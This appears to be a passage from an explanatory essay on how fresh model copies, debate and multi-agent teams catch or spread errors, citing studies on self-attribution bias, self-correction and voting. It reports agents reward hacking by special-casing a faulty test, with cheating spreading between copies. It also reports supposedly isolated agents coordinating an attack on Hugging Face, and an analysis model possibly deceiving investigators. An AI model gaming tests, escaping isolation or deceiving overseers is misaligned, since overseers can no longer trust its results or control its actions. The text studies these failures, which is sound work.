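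More copies would not have closed this gap. Reviewers with only the document found 79 of the 141 missing decisions in all three reviews, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none. Together, the three reviews found 98, or 70 per cent, whereas a single review with the conversation found 95 per cent on average. The copies missed the same decisions because none of them had the conversation.

Seeing the conversation made almost no difference to how well the reviewer caught defects that were visible in the document, even though the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This fits Song's corrected result, in which removing the conversation had no clear benefit. Giving Song's fresh copies the original request did not raise their scores either, probably because many of the planted errors could be detected from the work alone.

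Farrag also ran Google's full five-stage review procedure. It found 44.9 per cent of all the planted defects, compared with 50.4 per cent for a single fresh reviewer given only the document, and took about five times as long. Pooling three single reviews found 54.4 per cent and still took less time than the five-stage procedure, but left a person about 69 findings to read.

The scripted conversations were tidier than real ones, with each decision stated once and never reversed. The reviewer had not written the design, and language models did most of the scoring. A short record of decisions might help a reviewer as much as the whole conversation, but Farrag did not test one.

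### Why authorship might matter

A model may judge work more favourably when the work appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same output presented in different ways. The models tended to be more favourable when the output was their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just produced the output. Telling the model that it was the author made little difference.

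For code, the bias was larger when the code was wrong, which is when a review matters most. Ratings given in a new conversation separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for ratings given in a later turn of the conversation that produced the code. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

A new conversation may not remove a model's preference for writing like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and knowing who had written the answers did not explain this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

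Some of this preference may be justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. The preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were rating. Labels saying "self" raised the scores and "other" lowered them, even when the labels were false. This differs from Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship had little effect, possibly because nobody can prove a matter of taste right or wrong.

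### The same error under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error more readily when it seems to be someone else's. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 = 3, a model would typically object. If the same words stood in its own reply, it would often stop there. The blind spot measures the difference:

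- blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error)/(success rate after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models that do not reason at length. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Models trained to reason, whose training examples include many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

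Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect in agents. They placed a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they repeated the statement as a user's message, a tool's result or a note from memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the statement, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the statement within the model's own reasoning barely helped.

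The final answers did not improve significantly, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false statement. The difference still matters, because an uncorrected statement in the record may mislead the next instance that reads it. When Chen and colleagues told a model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, the model adopted false statements in 70 per cent of cases, up from 3.3 per cent. Telling a fresh copy in a handover note that the results are correct could weaken its review in the same way.

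In both experiments, the researchers inserted the errors. A model finds it harder to recognise its own mistakes, because they often come from something it does not know. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as a user's mistakes. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

Song and Farrag also used planted errors, so their figures may overstate how well a fresh copy finds a model's natural mistakes. GPT-5.5's repairs show that the share can be much higher than Tsui's, at least with a newer model and a prompt that asks it to look for bugs. How much a fresh copy catches therefore depends on whether the model made a slip or lacked the knowledge to do better.

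### Checks that do not rely on the model's judgment

A review by a fresh copy, or even by a different model, still relies on a language model to judge whether the work is right. Other checks draw on something besides a language model's judgment.

| Check | What it draws on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | What the program actually does | Cases that no test covers |
| A formal proof checker | Fixed rules for every step | A formal statement that does not express the intended claim |
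| New data or original sources | Facts outside the weights and the context | Claims that nobody looks up, and errors in the source |
| People | Knowledge of what the work is for, and experience of their own | Small slips in long or repetitive work |

Tests would have prevented most of the harm in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. If they had used a complete set of tests to choose between each of Claude's drafts and GPT-5.5's revision, they would have kept all 106 working drafts and gained three repairs, for a total of 109 out of 116, or 94 per cent instead of 82.8. Real tests are less complete than the hidden ones used to score the experiment, and a copy that writes tests for its own program may build the same misreading into both.

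Song's first paper has an example of an error that reading alone missed. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that did not match the tables. Another session, focused on the references, then found that seven of the 15 had invented co-authors or wrong initials. Even after both reviews, the published version credited Tsui with two percentages that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake only by checking every citation against its source.

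A proof checker gives the strongest assurance about the steps of an argument, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people care about, and a fresh copy can help by restating it in ordinary language. For a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the 60-second limit in Farrag's example, the developer who asked for it may be the only reliable source.

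### What a copy can still check well

A fresh copy helps catch slips, which are mistakes the original instance would probably not repeat, because a copy that redoes the faulty step will usually get a different result. It seldom catches mistakes that the shared weights make likely.

A copy is also useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Checking a finished Sudoku only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the starting digits are unchanged. The checker does not have to follow the author's reasoning, so it has less opportunity to repeat the author's mistake.

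Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on general knowledge and specialised science. A model needs much the same knowledge to judge whether a stated fact is true as it does to supply the fact, so a copy with the same gap in its knowledge cannot fill it. A fresh copy can still list which claims in a report someone should look up.

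The wording of the user's question can turn a hard judgment into an easy check. A fresh copy asked only whether 147 is the right answer to the ordered-triples problem may take the same shortcut and agree. If the user instead asks it to test whether cubes are spread evenly over the remainders on division by 9, it only has to work out nine small cubes.

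## What happens when parallel copies communicate

A copy that reviews another copy's work is no longer fully independent of it, because that work is now in its context. Many systems also let copies exchange messages or share files as they work. This can help the group do more, but it also makes the copies more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### A group as one long context

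A copy that has read the other copies' messages, m, draws its answer from P(y | task, m), much as a long-running instance draws on its own earlier answers. A misleading line in a message, like one in a shared file, can then affect every copy that reads it.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a proof shows that one instance can reproduce a team's behavior exactly under certain conditions. If every member of the team runs on the same model and reads the full shared history before acting, a single instance can play each role in turn and produce transcripts with the same probabilities as the team's. The proof also assumes that tools behave predictably, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history, and that sampling is deterministic or uses the same random draws. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, one instance performed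 about as well as such teams at lower cost.

Members of most teams also have private contexts, so the resemblance is only partial. But adding members may still bring little variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents with different personas that discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal. The study used embeddings to calculate an effective number of ideas. As groups grew from three to seven agents, the effective number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Seven agents therefore produced about 3.3 effective ideas, barely more than the 3.1 from three agents.

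### Debate and the first vote

In a debate between copies, the exchange follows a fixed procedure:

1. Each copy answers the question alone.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and answers again.
3. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides.

When copies that communicate do better than a single copy, the gain could come from the exchange or from having several answers to vote on. To separate the two, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate, using five copies of a model and seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

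| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues also tried debates in which each copy read only some of the others' answers, or in which a central agent combined the answers. None of these did better on average than the vote on first answers.

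For Qwen, much of the gap came from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99 per cent in the first vote to 76 per cent in the vote after two rounds of debate. On the other six sets, the two votes were nearly level, averaging 73.2 per cent before debate and 73.4 per cent after it. With arithmetic excluded, Llama's first vote was still 2.5 points ahead. The models were small and are now old, but the result was similar on two question sets with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights.

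Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief. Each copy starts with some units of belief in each possible answer, and adds one unit to an answer each time it reads that answer. Suppose a copy has six units for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers, including its own. If all five are right, its chance rises to 11/15, or 73 per cent. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47 per cent. On average three of the five are right, which leaves the chance at 9/15, still 60 per cent. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present one.

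Reading the answers therefore leaves each copy's average accuracy unchanged but makes the copies' answers more correlated. In this example, a vote on the first five answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for a vote after one round. If the copies start with only a tenth as many units, they give more weight to what they read, and the accuracy of the vote after one round falls to 64.6 per cent.

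In the model, right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Debate could do better if copies recognised sound arguments, or if something stopped them abandoning right answers. When the researchers used the answer key to do the latter, Qwen's average rose above 82 per cent. A user has no answer key, and two practical substitutes, which steered copies towards the majority's answer, averaged about 76 per cent at best, slightly below the plain vote.

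Debate can also produce agreement without much accuracy, as it did in the Fermi experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Agents also agreed readily in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025). When three Llama 3 agents could approve as many proposed answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of the discussions ended without a decision.

### How cheating spreads between copies

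Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether copies also pick up misconduct from each other. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most used gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

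In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The results below come from different experiments, all using gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
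| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

If 20 isolated agents each had a 7 per cent chance of cheating, one or two would cheat on average. If all 20 first saw a cheat that had been accepted, about 19 would cheat. Testing agents in isolation would therefore badly underestimate how often the group fails.

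Some agents cheated without a teammate's example. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

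Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. When the automatic check supplied the labels, most agents copied even a rejected cheat. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain the effect of the labels. They may also learn from the program how to pass the test, which they can still do when it is labeled as rejected. Vaid did not test removing rejected cheats from the record.

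A teammate's work influenced agents much as their own history did. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 did when the record presented it as a teammate's.

The first exposure seems to matter most. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread through agent teams, treats each exposure as another chance to adopt the error, so the chance of adoption grows with exposures as coverage grows with separate attempts. In Vaid's data for gpt-5.6-terra, the cheating rate was 17 per cent with no accepted cheat in view, 58 per cent with one and 68 per cent with three. If the second and third had been as effective as the first, the rate with three would have been about 89 per cent. It was lower perhaps because some agents resist the cheat or some problems make it hard.

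Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid controlled where the first cheat appeared but not where later ones did, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the agents. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents on a second problem cheated.

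Restarting with a fresh agent removed most of the influence of seeing an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen one and then received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if the first agent's record had been empty.

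These experiments covered one kind of programming task, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the same study, small models could pass cheating on to stronger ones, and cheats could survive the step that combines candidate programs. Choosing programs by test score would favour a cheat that exploits the score.

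### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

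The agents had read each other's messages, and at the height of the attack over 90 per cent of those active on the message board took part. The incident is therefore closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 independent observations. If the 1,200 agents had each made this choice in isolation, the rate of 58 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

The messages also connected agents that an evaluator would have counted as repeated trials. Some agents with the same task formed teams with their "exact duplicates". One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Much of the agents' joint effort was based on a mistaken belief about how the evaluation would score them, which they had drawn from the same research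 paper.

Agents sometimes developed the same behaviour without getting it from each other's messages. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave messages for it. About five hours later, another agent introduced the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents then copied it. The finished board alone did not show which agents had thought of mailboxes independently and which had copied the idea.

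The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, so the analysis was not fully independent of the agents being studied. Wijk and colleagues report that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and that they could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. They checked its work by hand where they could.

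### What communication adds

Communication lets a group divide its work. If ten copies each pick one of ten files at random, they will inspect 6.5 different files on average, and fewer if they tend to favor the same ones. With a shared list, they can inspect all ten. The coordinator at OpenAI complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The investigators still judged that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have done alone.

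*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when teams help, using 260 combinations of model, team design and task set. The tasks covered finance, web research, planning, office work and software. Every design had about the same total computing budget.

| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
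| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the text of the logs, of how far errors spread and create extra work. Judging by completion rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, not 17 times as often, and teams with a coordinator failed at almost the same rate as one agent. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

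The independent teams were also unusually weak, because each agent had only part of the budget and the system joined their outputs without voting on or comparing them. The result therefore shows the harm of pooling unchecked work, but it provides little evidence about separate copies whose answers are voted on or tested.

The average hides large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, one agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for the best team design. Teams also tended to help less on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

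Messages can spread corrections as well as errors. In one of Vaid's experiments with unlabelled work, a cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted. An honest agent's note had almost no effect when it was in the record rather than the chat.

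### Keeping first answers separate

A group can have both separate answers and the benefits of discussion if its members work separately first. Chen and colleagues tried this with the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which members write down their ideas before anyone speaks. Those groups began with more varied ideas than groups that started by talking. Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft a solution before the discussion, which raised performance by up to 3.3 per cent. Another method, which limited how much agents communicated while they improved their answers, raised it by up to 7.4 per cent.

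For a task where the user wants independent answers, a workable order is:

1. **Separate the copies fully.** Each needs its own context and its own copy of any files it can change. Caches, logs and other shared services can carry messages too, so the user should check the separation instead of assuming it. One simple test is to give one copy a harmless, unique phrase and search the others' contexts for it.
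2. **Save the first answers.** The user should take any vote, and measure any disagreement, before the copies read each other's work.
3. **Check work before sharing it.** Vaid recommends labelling a program accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and delivering any warning before that label appears.
4. **Treat later answers as revisions.** Five copies that agree after a discussion have not provided five new votes. If the group changes its answer, the reason for the change needs its own check.

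Keeping the copies separate preserves any disagreement between them, though it does not remove errors that come from their shared weights. Suppose five copies first answer the ordered-triples problem with 147, 147, 735, 147 and 201, then discuss it and all settle on 147. Someone who saved only the final answers would see unanimous agreement. The first answers would show that two copies had disagreed and give the user a reason to check 735, which is correct.
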